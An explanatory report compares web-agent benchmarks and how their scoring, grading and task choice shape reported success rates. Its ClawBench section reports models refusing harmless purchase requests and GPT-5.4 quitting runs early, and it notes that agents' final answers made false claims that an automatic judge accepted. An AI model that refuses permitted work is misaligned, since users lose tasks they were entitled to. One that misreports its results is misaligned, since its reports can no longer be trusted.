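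## MiniWoB++ and Mind2Web: simulated pages and recorded actions

Researchers tested many early web agents, including HTML-T5, on two benchmarks that don't use live websites. MiniWoB++ uses small simulated pages, and Mind2Web uses recordings of people using real websites. By the end of 2023, the best agents completed 99.2% of tasks on MiniWoB++ and about 10% on Mind2Web. Neither figure reliably indicates how well those agents could perform on a real website, mostly because of how the two tests work.

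### Small pages that grade themselves

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks for agents that use a keyboard and mouse. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended it to MiniWoB++ by adding longer tasks, freer wording and pages with changing layouts. Each page measures 160 by 210 pixels. Deng and colleagues report an average of 28 elements per page and 3.6 actions per task.

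One task shows a small email inbox with an instruction such as "Forward Bob's message to Alice". The agent needs four actions:

1. Click Bob's message.
2. Click the "Forward" button.
3. Type "Alice" into the address field.
4. Click "Send".

A program builds the page from a random seed, a number that fixes all of the program's random choices. A different seed gives another run of the same task (an episode), with different senders and perhaps an instruction to delete a message instead of forwarding it. Researchers can give two agents the same or nearly the same episodes by using the same seeds. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, warns in *Basic Usage* that some tasks vary even with a fixed seed, for example because their animations depend on the clock.

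Grading is automatic because the program that writes the instruction also sets the correct outcome. Liu and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure at the end of the episode, with no credit for partial progress. The library can also reward speed. In an example on PyPI, the Python package index, the agent waits two seconds before clicking the button and gets about 0.8 instead of 1, which is consistent with a reward that falls steadily to zero over a ten-second time limit. Published success rates usually don't depend on speed within the limit.

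An agent cannot do well on these tasks by memorizing answers. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the flight-booking task alone has over 1.9 billion possible versions. But every version uses the same kind of page, so an agent that has trained on the task has already seen the form with other cities and dates.

### HTML-T5 on 56 tasks

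Gur and colleagues tested HTML-T5 on 56 MiniWoB++ tasks, running 100 episodes of each. The table compares its largest version with earlier agents. All but the last learned by imitating recorded demonstrations.

| Agent | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Net | 2.4 million | 32.0% |
| WebN-T5 | 12,000 | 48.4% |
| HTML-T5 | 12,000 | 67.1% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion parameters | 347,000 | 79.0% |
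| HTML-T5 | 347,000 | 85.6% |
| Synapse, using GPT-3.5 | a few in each prompt | 99.2% |

The fairest comparison in the table is between HTML-T5 and WebN-T5, an earlier Google model, because both learned from the same number of demonstrations and were tested on the same 56 tasks. HTML-T5 led by 18.7 points. A LongT5 model of the same size, without the extra training on HTML, succeeded 60.4% of the time, so the HTML training added about 7 points. The other 12 came from LongT5's own advantages over WebN-T5, such as its form of attention.

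HTML-T5's success rate varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. With 12,000 demonstrations, it never succeeded at booking a flight, entering a date or entering a time, but with 347,000 it succeeded at least 99% of the time on all three. It reached that level on 36 of the 56 tasks, while on seven others it succeeded in 37% of episodes or fewer. For instance, it could almost never set a number with a spinner (a field with small up and down arrows). On a task that requires the same action on every matching social-media post, its success rate fell from 84% to 31% with the larger set of demonstrations.

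The agent with the 85.6% average is therefore reliable on most of these tasks and almost always fails on a few, rather than failing one attempt in seven on every task.

### Why MiniWoB++ scores are hard to compare

Because the results are so uneven, the choice of tasks has a large effect on the average. Without its seven worst tasks, HTML-T5 would average about 95% instead of 85.6%. Chance has a much smaller effect, since the standard error from the random versions of each task is below one point over 5,600 episodes.

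Researchers have rarely tested agents on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues used the 40 of the 80 original MiniWoB tasks that an agent could do by clicking elements and typing words from the instruction, which excluded tasks such as measuring the angle between two lines. The agents that Zheng and colleagues compared with Synapse included one that had scored 90.6% on 54 tasks and another that had scored 92.9% on 53. Synapse scored 99.2% on 64 tasks, with 50 episodes each, but Gur and colleagues list that score next to their own results for 56 tasks. Humphreys and colleagues tested their agent on all 104 tasks then available. They found direct comparison with earlier work so difficult that they compared their agent with the best published result for each task.

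Comparing agents by their training data can also be misleading. In the table, their agent, CC-Net, has a lower score than WebN-T5 despite having 200 times as many demonstrations, but the 32.0% appears to be for a version that learned only by imitation. The main version combined the same demonstrations with reinforcement learning, and its average over the 104 tasks matched that of the human participants. On the flight-booking task, the success rate was 0% with imitation alone and 87% with both methods.

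CC-Net also had a harder task than HTML-T5, because it had to position a mouse pointer and press keys, while HTML-T5 only had to output an element's reference number. CC-Net learned language from the tasks themselves, with a vocabulary of 370 words, whereas HTML-T5 had already trained on ordinary text and millions of pieces of HTML. The number of demonstrations doesn't include that earlier training, and it omits even more for Synapse, because GPT-3.5 had already trained on far more text.

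### What a near-perfect score establishes

Synapse's 99.2% success rate is good evidence that by 2023 a general language model could follow short, explicit instructions on small pages if it had a few worked examples. Zheng and colleagues supplied examples for only 48 of the 64 tasks, and the success rate was still almost 100% on the other 16. But some of those 16, such as another version of the email inbox, closely resembled tasks with examples.

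GPT-3.5 could struggle even with these pages in their raw form. The list of flights was too long for its context window, so Synapse had the model write a short program to extract the relevant parts. On an inbox task with instructions in people's own words, reducing the page to the relevant parts raised the success rate from 52% to 100%.

The score is weak evidence of how well an agent would do the rest of the job. As Humphreys and colleagues note, a script writes the instructions and code maps each one to an exact outcome, so the agent never has to work out what a vague request means. The tasks are also short, and HTML-T5++ did much worse when its developers combined them into longer ones. A score of 99.2% also leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

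### Real pages and recorded actions

Mind2Web has the realistic pages that MiniWoB++ lacks. Deng and colleagues collected 2,350 tasks on 137 websites popular in the United States, covering travel, shopping, entertainment, services and information. One task is to find a minivan to rent in Brooklyn from 5 to 8 April for a 22-year-old. Another is to check which restaurants in Boston offer pickup at a certain time.

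Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, thought up the tasks and then demonstrated them. At each step, the worker selected an element and then chose whether to click it, type into it or pick an option from its menu. The recording tool saved the page along with the action. If a click would affect the outside world, such as by posting a comment or booking an appointment, the worker could have the tool record it without carrying it out.

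Mind2Web's recordings are cleaner than ordinary browsing. Workers practised each task and closed any pop-up windows before recording, and the researchers chose only sites that their tool could open without trouble. A model tested on Mind2Web therefore never has to dismiss a cookie notice or get past a CAPTCHA. The researchers later removed unnecessary steps from 187 tasks and reworded 390 task descriptions to fit the recorded actions better.

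Of the 2,350 tasks, 1,009 are for training. The rest form three test sets, which differ in how closely they resemble the training data.

| Test set | Tasks | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 252 | Same websites, different tasks |
| New websites | 177 | Different websites, same broad subject areas |
| New domains | 912 | Different subject areas (information and services) |

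### Scoring a short trajectory by hand

At each step, the model receives the task, the saved page and the list of actions that the person had taken so far. It names an element and an operation, and a program compares its answer with the recording. Deng and colleagues report four measures:

- Element accuracy is the share of steps on which the model picks the recorded element or an equivalent one, such as the text inside the same button.
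- Operation F1 measures how well the words of the operation match. If *P* is the share of the model's words that are in the recording, and *R* the share of the recording's words that are in the model's answer, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).
- Step success rate is the share of steps on which both the element and the whole operation are right.
- Task success rate is the share of tasks in which every step is right.

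For the first three, the researchers average over the steps of each task and then over the tasks, so a three-step task counts as much as a fifteen-step one.

One of their recorded tasks is to find a flight from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin, Texas. Suppose its first four actions were the whole task and a model gave the answers in the second column.

| Recorded action | Model's answer | Element | Operation F1 | Step |
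|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure field: type "Springfield" | Departure field: type "Springfield IL" | Right | 0.8 | Fail |
| "Springfield, IL" in the list: click | The same | Right | 1 | Pass |
| Destination field: type "Austin" | The same | Right | 1 | Pass |
| "Austin, TX" in the list: click | Date field: click | Wrong | 1 | Fail |

On the first step, the model's operation has three words ("type", "Springfield" and "IL"), two of which are in the recording. So *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8. On the last step, the operation scores 1 even though the model clicked the wrong place, because the recorded operation was also a click.

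For these four answers, the model's element accuracy is 75%, its operation F1 is 95%, its step success rate is 50% and its task success rate is 0%. On the airline's real website, typing "Springfield IL" might well have brought up the right airport.

### From steps to whole tasks

The next table gives results on the new-task set. HTML-T5 and Flan-T5 were trained on Mind2Web's recordings, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were given examples only in their prompts.

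| Model | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML-T5 | 60.6% | 81.7% | 57.8% | 10.3% |
| MindAct with Flan-T5 | 55.1% | 75.7% | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| MindAct with GPT-4 | 41.6% | 60.6% | 36.2% | 2.0% |
| Synapse with GPT-3.5 | 34.0% | not reported | 30.6% | 2.4% |

Synapse was nearly perfect on MiniWoB++ but completed only about one task in 40 on Mind2Web. HTML-T5 did best, but it chose from a shortlist of elements already made by MindAct's ranking model, so this did not test its ability to find elements on a full page. Because GPT-4 was expensive at the time, Deng and colleagues ran it on only 50 tasks from each set, so its 2.0% success rate represents one completed task.

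All the models Deng and colleagues tested did worse on unfamiliar websites, and about equally badly whether or not the subject area was also new. The researchers concluded that the difficulty came more from the variety of website designs than from the subject matter. HTML-T5's step success rate also fell, to 42.9% on new websites and 48.3% in new domains, and its task success rate fell to between 5% and 6% in both cases.

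The gap between step success rates and task success rates is large, but smaller than it would be if errors were independent. If HTML-T5 had an independent 57.8% chance of getting each of the average task's 7.3 actions right, it would complete about 2% of tasks (0.578^7.3). It completed 10.3%, or 26 of the 252. The same calculation gives 0.8% for MindAct with Flan-T5, which completed 5.2%. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some of the tasks.

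Part of the reason is that some tasks are short. At 57.8% per step, a three-step task has a 19% chance of success and a thirteen-step task less than 0.1%, so short tasks account for nearly all the successes. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) sorted a sample of 90 Mind2Web tasks by length and counted 37 with up to four actions, 35 with five to nine and 18 with ten or more. If those groups average about 3, 7 and 13 actions, independent errors would give a task success rate of about 9%. This is a rough estimate because the tasks in their sample are somewhat shorter than those in the new-task set, but it suggests that differences in length could explain most of the gap. Differences in difficulty, such as whether a website is plain or cluttered, would explain the rest.

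### Two biases that do not cancel out

One bias is that a valid sequence of actions counts as wrong if it differs from the recorded one. For example, if the person searching for a flat set the number of bedrooms first, a model that starts with the maximum rent fails that step and therefore the whole task. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their rules for equivalent elements help with different ways of clicking the same button, but not with different sequences of actions.

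An agent can be marked wrong even when it follows the same route as the recording. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which describes an agent trained on recordings of people's work in business software, reports that the scoring marked some elements wrong even though they did the same thing as the recorded one. The agent also tended to click on a text box before typing in it, as many people do. Mind2Web's recordings omit that click, so it counted as an error even though it was harmless.

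The other bias favours the model. After a wrong answer, Mind2Web starts the next step from the page the person reached, with the person's actions as the history. If the model chose Springfield, Missouri, instead of Springfield, Illinois, on a live website, it would get the wrong flights, and every later step might be wasted. In Mind2Web, the next page shows the right airport, and the model can still score on all the remaining steps.

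These biases affect the two measures differently. Putting the model back on the right path raises its step success rate, since it never has to act on a page that its own mistake produced. This doesn't raise the task success rate, because one error has already failed the task. The task success rate is too low because the evaluation rejects other valid routes and gives the model no chance to notice and repair a mistake. A step success rate of 57.8% may therefore overstate an agent's ability, while a task success rate of 10.3%, from the same answers, understates it.

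### The same agent on recorded and live pages

Zheng, Gou and colleagues measured the size of this effect with an agent called SeeAct, which used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could process images. GPT-4V received a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a car-rental site. It then picked the matching element from a multiple-choice list. In a second version, a person located the element GPT-4V had described, so the researchers could measure how well it chose actions separately from how well it found elements on the page.

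The researchers scored both versions, and two text-only models, on 90 Mind2Web tasks in the usual way. They then ran all four on the live websites, where a person watched each run, checked the actions for safety and judged whether the agent had completed the task. The table gives task success rates. The middle column shows the recorded score if one wrong step is allowed.

| Agent | Recorded pages | Recorded, one error allowed | Live websites |
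|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating elements | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct completed 3 of the 90 tasks when every action had to match the recording, and 34 on the live websites. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the many valid ways of doing a task. With one error allowed on the recorded pages, SeeAct still completed only 11 tasks, so most of its live successes were probably on tasks where its answers had differed from the recording at two or more steps. SeeAct may also have done better on the live websites because it could correct its mistakes. In one example, GPT-4V identified a wrongly formatted phone number and proposed correcting it.

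For the live test, the researchers updated the dates in tasks such as flight searches and replaced tasks that no longer worked because a website had changed. Human judgement is also more forgiving than exact matching. These differences from the recorded test could account for a few tasks, but are unlikely to account for 31.

The ranking of the agents also changed, which is a more serious problem for the benchmark. Measured against the recorded actions, Flan-T5 scored slightly higher than SeeAct, and with one error allowed it scored twice as high. On live websites, SeeAct completed more than four times as many tasks as Flan-T5. Flan-T5 had trained on Mind2Web's demonstrations, so it had probably learned to act in the same order and manner as the workers who recorded them. That helps much more with matching those workers' actions than with completing the tasks.

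Also, no fixed factor converts recorded success rates into live ones. The live rate was about eleven times the recorded one for SeeAct but only twice for Flan-T5. We therefore can't calculate how HTML-T5, which scored 10.3% on the recordings, would have done on live websites. Its live success rate might well have been closer to 20% than to 100%, since it was trained on the same recordings as Flan-T5, but that is a guess from a single comparison.

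### Where the two benchmarks stand in 2026

MiniWoB++ is now used more for training and testing agents than for ranking them. The Farama Foundation maintains it as a free library of over 100 tasks, and its small pages suit reinforcement learning, which needs many attempts and an automatic reward. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) uses it this way, with an agent that sees only a screenshot and acts by coordinates. The paper excludes every task that requires typing, so its results cover yet another subset. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, offers 125 MiniWoB tasks and runs one episode of each by default. A run this small can check that a model and its scaffold work together at all, but it can't rank the leading agents of 2026.

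Mind2Web's recordings are still useful for training and for comparing two versions of an agent on the same pages, as ReasoningBank's developers did in 2025. The comparison is most reliable when both versions have trained on the recordings or neither has. For their main results, developers have largely moved to live tests such as Online-Mind2Web, on which Ai2 and Webwright's developers both reported success rates in 2026. Many of the original tasks would not work unchanged on live sites because they named dates that had passed or relied on pages that no longer exist.

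## Live websites: from WebVoyager to long and state-changing tasks

A test on live websites avoids both of Mind2Web's biases, because the agent can take any route that works and a wrong click changes the page the agent sees next. By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates close to 90% on the most popular live test, WebVoyager. But the same agents, and some much newer ones, did far worse on later tests with different tasks.

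### Where the 90% scores came from

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, GitHub, Coursera and Google Flights. Some tasks are adapted from Mind2Web, and a language model wrote others like them. One task is to find a vegetarian lasagne recipe that uses zucchini and has at least four stars.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a simple agent that wrote a Google query, clicked on one of the results and looked for the answer there. It did nothing else on the site, such as setting a filter or filling in a form. It completed 51% of 100 WebVoyager tasks spread across the 15 sites, which suggests that about half of the benchmark requires little more than a web search.

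*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found further problems. Two people checked each of the 643 tasks, and about 15% asked for facts that a model may know from its training, such as the men's 100-metre world record. The researchers also compared how developers had produced their scores. The table shows some of these scores, including those for Operator (OpenAI's web agent), Project Mariner (Google DeepMind's) and Agent-E (Emergence AI's).

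| Agent | Tasks used | Who graded | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's original agent | 643 | People and an automatic judge | 57% |
| Agent-E | 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic judge | 85.8% |
| Operator | Some removed, number unknown | Unknown | 87% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic judge, people rechecked failures | 89% |
| Project Mariner with tree search | Some removed, number unknown | Three people per task | 90.5% |

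Some of these choices raised the scores. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. If all 55 counted as failures, the 89% score would fall to 81%. Human reviewers then rechecked only the runs that the automatic judge had marked as failed or unclear, so their corrections could raise the score but not lower it. Skyvern's developers changed some tasks, for instance by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five, which is much easier to find because few recipes have a perfect rating.

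### A broader test with human graders

Xue and colleagues built a replacement called Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. They first checked 650 random tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated recorded solution. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote another 24, took 34 from an earlier live version of Mind2Web and wrote 75 new ones for popular sites. They left out vague tasks. They also left out sites with strong protection against automated browsers, so the benchmark measures how well agents do on sites they can access.

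A task's difficulty rating depends on how many steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks took up to five steps, the 143 medium ones six to ten, and the 74 hard ones at least eleven. The simple Google agent completed 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including about half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

The researchers then tested six web agents. They started each run on a given website and instructed the agent not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

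| Agent | Success rate, Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 with computer use | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 with computer use | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

With 300 tasks, the standard error is nearly 3 points, so the ranking of the last four agents is unreliable, and even Operator's lead over Claude 3.7 could be due to chance. The gap between these two and the rest is far too large to be due to chance. SeeAct dates from early 2024, and the other three agents in the bottom group, all newer, showed no measurable improvement over it on these tasks.

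Browser Use's success rate fell from 89% on WebVoyager to 30% on Online-Mind2Web. Part of this drop may come from the grading, because Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's automatic judge often passed tasks based on false claims in an agent's final answer. But people graded Agent-E on both benchmarks, and its success rate still fell from 73.2% to 28.0%. Unless its developers graded very generously, most of that drop must come from the harder tasks and the ban on Google.

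Setting the wrong filter or sorting option, or none at all, accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors. It often overlooked or misapplied limits on numbers and dates. In the rental search from the first section, this would mean returning a two-bedroom home in New York for $9,000. On the tasks it completed, Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks took it up to 44 minutes.

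### Operator on a repaired WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues repaired WebVoyager, producing a version with 535 tasks. Each instruction names the website to use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. Where a task said to "book" a hotel, the agent now only has to find one, which is what the original graders had usually wanted. They also replaced the easiest tasks with harder ones and wrote criteria for success.

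The researchers were more lenient about obstacles outside the agent's control. A person could solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and they repeated a run if the website had gone down, but not if the agent failed because of its own mistakes.

On this version, Operator completed 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported for the original. Its success rate varied widely between sites, with 100% on Apple's website and 35% on Booking.com.

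The 18-point difference does not prove OpenAI's figure wrong, because the tasks had changed and it is unclear which ones OpenAI used. Akkil and colleagues are also from Emergence AI, whose Agent-E competes with Operator. However, Xue and colleagues, who had no such connection and used mostly different tasks, arrived at 61.3%, so two careful human evaluations put Operator in the sixties.

### How live tasks expire

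Both groups had to repair old tasks because websites had changed. The simplest problem is dates that have passed, which appear in more than 75 WebVoyager tasks, such as one about a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Developers usually move the dates forward, but this can change how hard the task is. If a calendar shows one month at a time, booking a stay eight months away takes more clicks than booking one next week. Akkil and colleagues therefore use a formula, which in the Bali task always sets the arrival date 20 days after the test.

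Other changes are harder to fix automatically. A website may remove a feature, move it to another page or begin to block automated browsers. Pages can also vary with the visitor's location. The sports site ESPN, for example, hides some sports from its home page in some places.

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of how quickly Mind2Web's tasks expired: 12% of a sample within a year, and nearly half within two years. These don't fit a single steady rate, since losing 12% a year would remove only about 23% in two years. The higher estimate, 47%, comes from Xue and colleagues, who also counted tasks whose recorded solution no longer worked. An agent might still complete such a task another way, so the share that had become impossible was probably lower.

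Xue and colleagues plan to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different years may then be based on partly different tasks and on websites that have changed. Akkil and colleagues recommend removing expired tasks from the benchmark and recalculating all earlier scores without them, which is only possible if developers publish their results for each task.

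Another solution is to avoid live websites altogether. Yuan and colleagues had AI agents generate 934 tasks, each with its own small website, and add cookie notices, pop-up advertisements and slow loading. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 75.9% of the tasks. These websites never change, so anyone can repeat the test. But they contain only the obstacles that the generating agents put there, and real sites can have others that nobody anticipated.

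### Online-Mind2Web scores since 2025

Scores on Online-Mind2Web rose quickly after the first results. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a leaderboard last updated in April 2026, lists the scores with notes on how developers obtained them. The table combines some of the leaderboard's entries with the result for Webwright, the coding agent described earlier.

| System | Success rate | Who graded |
|---|---|---|
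| Operator | 61.3% | People (Xue and colleagues) |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | People (reported by Yutori) |
| Navigator, from Yutori | 78.7% | People (reported by Yutori) |
| Webwright with GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | Model judge |
| Agent Browser Protocol with Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5% | Not stated, but all results are public |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's computer use | 93.0% | OpenAI, with a judge that reads screenshots |
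| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Browser Use, with its own judge agent |

The highest human-graded score in the table is 78.7%, reported by the company that developed the agent. Higher scores come from model judges or from graders the leaderboard does not identify. Browser Use's 97% and OpenAI's 93% come from different judges, so they don't show which system is better. OpenAI has not published its runs, so nobody else can regrade them.

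The actions developers allow an agent to take can also affect the result. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, asks developers to start each task on the specified website, because an agent that starts from Google Search may find an easier site. Google followed this rule for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use by removing the actions for searching and for opening a web address.

A score also depends on the scaffold. *Online Mind2Web*, a Princeton leaderboard of agents run in scaffolds such as SeeAct and Browser Use, lists 28.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is half the rate Xue and colleagues measured for the same model with Anthropic's computer-use tools, although the grading may also have differed.

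By late 2026, the largest developers were mostly reporting other tests. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives only a speed result for what the company calls "the Mind2Web benchmark". With an updated scaffold, the new model finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. For accuracy, OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which covers desktop software and awards partial credit. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* also compares models on a version of OSWorld, with 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

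The available web results for newer Claude models come from companies that sell tools for web agents. Browser Use ran Claude Fable 5 on its own set of 100 live tasks. The model completed 80, 12 more than GPT-5.5, and the run cost $581. According to Tabbit's *Claude Fable 5.1 Official Release* (2026), Browserbase reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.1 on its hardest browser test, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 5 and 57% for Claude Fable 5. These figures cannot be added to the table above because the tasks are different.

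Online-Mind2Web may have become too easy to distinguish between the best systems. A score of 97% means failing nine of the 300 tasks, and some of those nine may have expired.

### ClawBench: buying, booking and applying

Most live tests only ask an agent to find something, since nobody wants it to place hundreds of real orders. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, found a way to test such actions on real websites. Their benchmark has 153 tasks on 144 sites, such as ordering skincare products, applying for a job or setting up a meeting poll. It works as follows:

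1. A person completes the task on the real website while the researchers record the session. The person uses supplied files and personal details, such as an address.
2. An annotator identifies the final request, the message from the browser that would place the order or send the application.
3. The agent receives the same task and works on the same website, with a limit of 30 minutes. Software monitors everything its browser sends.
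4. If the agent triggers the final request, the software saves the contents and blocks the request before it reaches the website.
5. A model judge compares the agent's run with the person's and decides whether it passes.

In the 153 human runs, the software blocked the final requests without interfering with ordinary browsing. The researchers excluded tasks they couldn't make safe this way and tasks that require a code sent to a phone or a check of identity documents.

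All eight models used the same scaffold, OpenClaw. The third column gives the number of browser actions in a typical (median) run.

| Model | Success rate | Browser actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 |

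Sixty-eight of the 153 tasks were not completed by any model, and no task was completed by all eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored well below the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which suggests that the scores depend on more than general ability.

Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs, some of which had more than one fault. In eight, the website blocked the automated browser. In seven, the agent did nearly everything but stopped before the final submission. On the skincare site Soko Glam, for example, it put a cleanser and a serum in the basket and went to the checkout, but the run ended while it was typing the street address. In five runs, it got no further than logging in or signing up, and in four it chose the wrong version of a product.

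Blocking can lead to other mistakes. The user had asked GLM-5 to submit an application through the property site Zillow. When Zillow denied it access, the agent went to a different rental site and did not submit an application there either.

An agent can pass without placing the order. The success rates add up to 215 passed runs, but only 111 of the 1,224 runs triggered the final request, so at least 104 passes, or nearly half, came without it. The rules allow this if the agent completes all the earlier steps and something blocks it at an accepted end point. Those runs had no final request in which to check the address or quantity.

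Claude Sonnet 4.6 has since reached 68.4% with Jiang and colleagues' skill cards, surpassing the previous best of 33.3%. Better guidance could therefore have prevented many of the original failures.

### Odysseys: long tasks across several websites

Odysseys tests whether an agent can keep going through a long piece of research. Jang and colleagues asked 248 people in the United States and Britain to label parts of their own browsing history as tasks. The researchers kept 696 of the resulting 2,380 short tasks. They then had GPT-5.4 combine related tasks into longer ones, checked the results and kept 90. They wrote another 30 themselves and selected 80 more from tasks a model had written in the same style.

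The instructions in Odysseys average 272 words. In one task, the user may need a knee operation and wants a spreadsheet of exactly ten surgeons in New York. The agent must confirm on each surgeon's official page that they perform the right procedure, leave all ten pages open in tabs, and summarize which hospitals appear most often. Unlike ClawBench, Odysseys avoids purchases and other actions with lasting effects.

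Each task has about six requirements, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate at publication, 44.5%, but it met 68.9% of the requirements on average. GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% of tasks and met 55.4% of requirements. Much of the work in a failed run may therefore still be useful to someone willing to finish it.

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and 109 of the 200 are hard. GPT-5.4 completed 80.0% of the easy tasks, 58.7% of the medium ones and 3.7% of the hard ones. If the three groups were equal in size, its average would be 47% instead of 33.5%.

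Both models scored zero on tasks with 10 to 30 similar parts, such as planning a trip to every Major League Baseball stadium. On the baseball trip, they got stuck collecting the game schedules and never reached the flights or hotels. Splitting such a task between several agents might help, as it did in the planning experiments of Oota and colleagues.

Two systems described earlier have since scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 44.5%. MolmoWeb 2 passed it narrowly, and GPT-5.4 in the Webwright scaffold passed it by more than 15 points.

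### WebRetriever: finding the page and reading the answer

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, made a much broader test, with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. It includes professional tasks, such as finding a company's financial reports, as well as everyday ones. The agents start on a given website and can't use search engines. The benchmark has three parts:

- In the first, with 1,000 tasks, the agent has to reach the right page with the right search settings.
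- In the second, also with 1,000 tasks, it has the same job but receives a written manual. The two parts share 550 tasks.
- In the third, with 100 tasks, it also has to extract the correct answer from the page.

The table gives success rates as judged by people.

| Agent | Reach the page | With a manual | Give the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with computer use | 37.1% | 45.2% | 21.0% |
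| Claude 4.5 with computer use | 28.1% | 36.3% | 16.0% |
| Browser Use | 24.0% | 31.6% | 11.0% |
| SeeAct | 9.2% | 17.1% | 6.0% |

The third part shows that a test of navigation alone can miss many wrong answers. When Dong and colleagues required only that the agent reach the right page on those 100 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 43% and Claude 4.5 on 34%. Both then answered correctly on only about half of the pages they reached.

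A language model wrote the manuals from successful runs, so they described a route that worked. Even so, on the same tasks, they raised the success rates of the two strongest agents by only about 8 points. Jiang and colleagues' skill cards more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on ClawBench. This may mean that newer models are better at following written guidance, but the comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and guidance also differed.

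All the agents in this test used models from 2025 or earlier. Their low scores show that the tasks were hard for those models, but they are weak evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Why GPT-5.4 scored 93%, 33.5% and 6.5%

Researchers have run GPT-5.4 on three of these benchmarks, and on two of them with more than one scaffold.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Success rate |
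|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | OpenAI's own | 93.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Webwright | 86.7% |
| Odysseys | Webwright | 60.1% |
| Odysseys | Conventional agent | 33.5% |
| ClawBench | OpenClaw | 6.5% |

The Webwright results help separate the effect of the tasks from that of the scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored 86.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 60.1% on Odysseys with Webwright, but only 33.5% on Odysseys with the conventional agent. Longer tasks and a less suitable scaffold therefore each account for about half of the total drop, or 26.6 points, though this split is approximate because the two benchmarks also use different graders.

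Task length is the most likely reason for the first half. In Online-Mind2Web, three-quarters of the tasks took a person ten steps or fewer, and GPT-5.4 scored 80% on the easy tasks in Odysseys even in the conventional agent.

Task difficulty alone can't explain why GPT-5.4 scored only 6.5% on ClawBench. The tasks are harder in some ways, since they involve long forms and personal details, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of them in the same scaffold. On Odysseys, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had done slightly worse than GPT-5.4 (31.0% against 33.5%).

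Blocking by websites can't explain most of it either. ClawBench, unlike Online-Mind2Web, doesn't exclude heavily protected sites, so blocking probably lowers every model's score on it. But in a typical GPT-5.4 run, the researchers recorded no browser requests to any website, so at least half of its runs must have ended before a site could block it.

GPT-5.4's main problem was stopping too early. It ended the run itself on 85 of the 153 tasks. Some of these exits may have been refusals, because Zhang and colleagues report that models sometimes refused harmless requests with real consequences, such as a purchase. In other runs, GPT-5.4 gave up. Asked to create a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle, it couldn't select times in the calendar, tried about a dozen workarounds in code, then offered to use a different site and stopped. Qwen 3.5 completed the same poll by entering the four times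 one after another.

GPT-5.4 also stopped early on some Odysseys tasks, so the problem is not unique to OpenClaw. Running GPT-5.4 on ClawBench in Webwright, with its self-check, would show how much of the gap to Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from stopping early and how much from difficulty with the forms and purchases.

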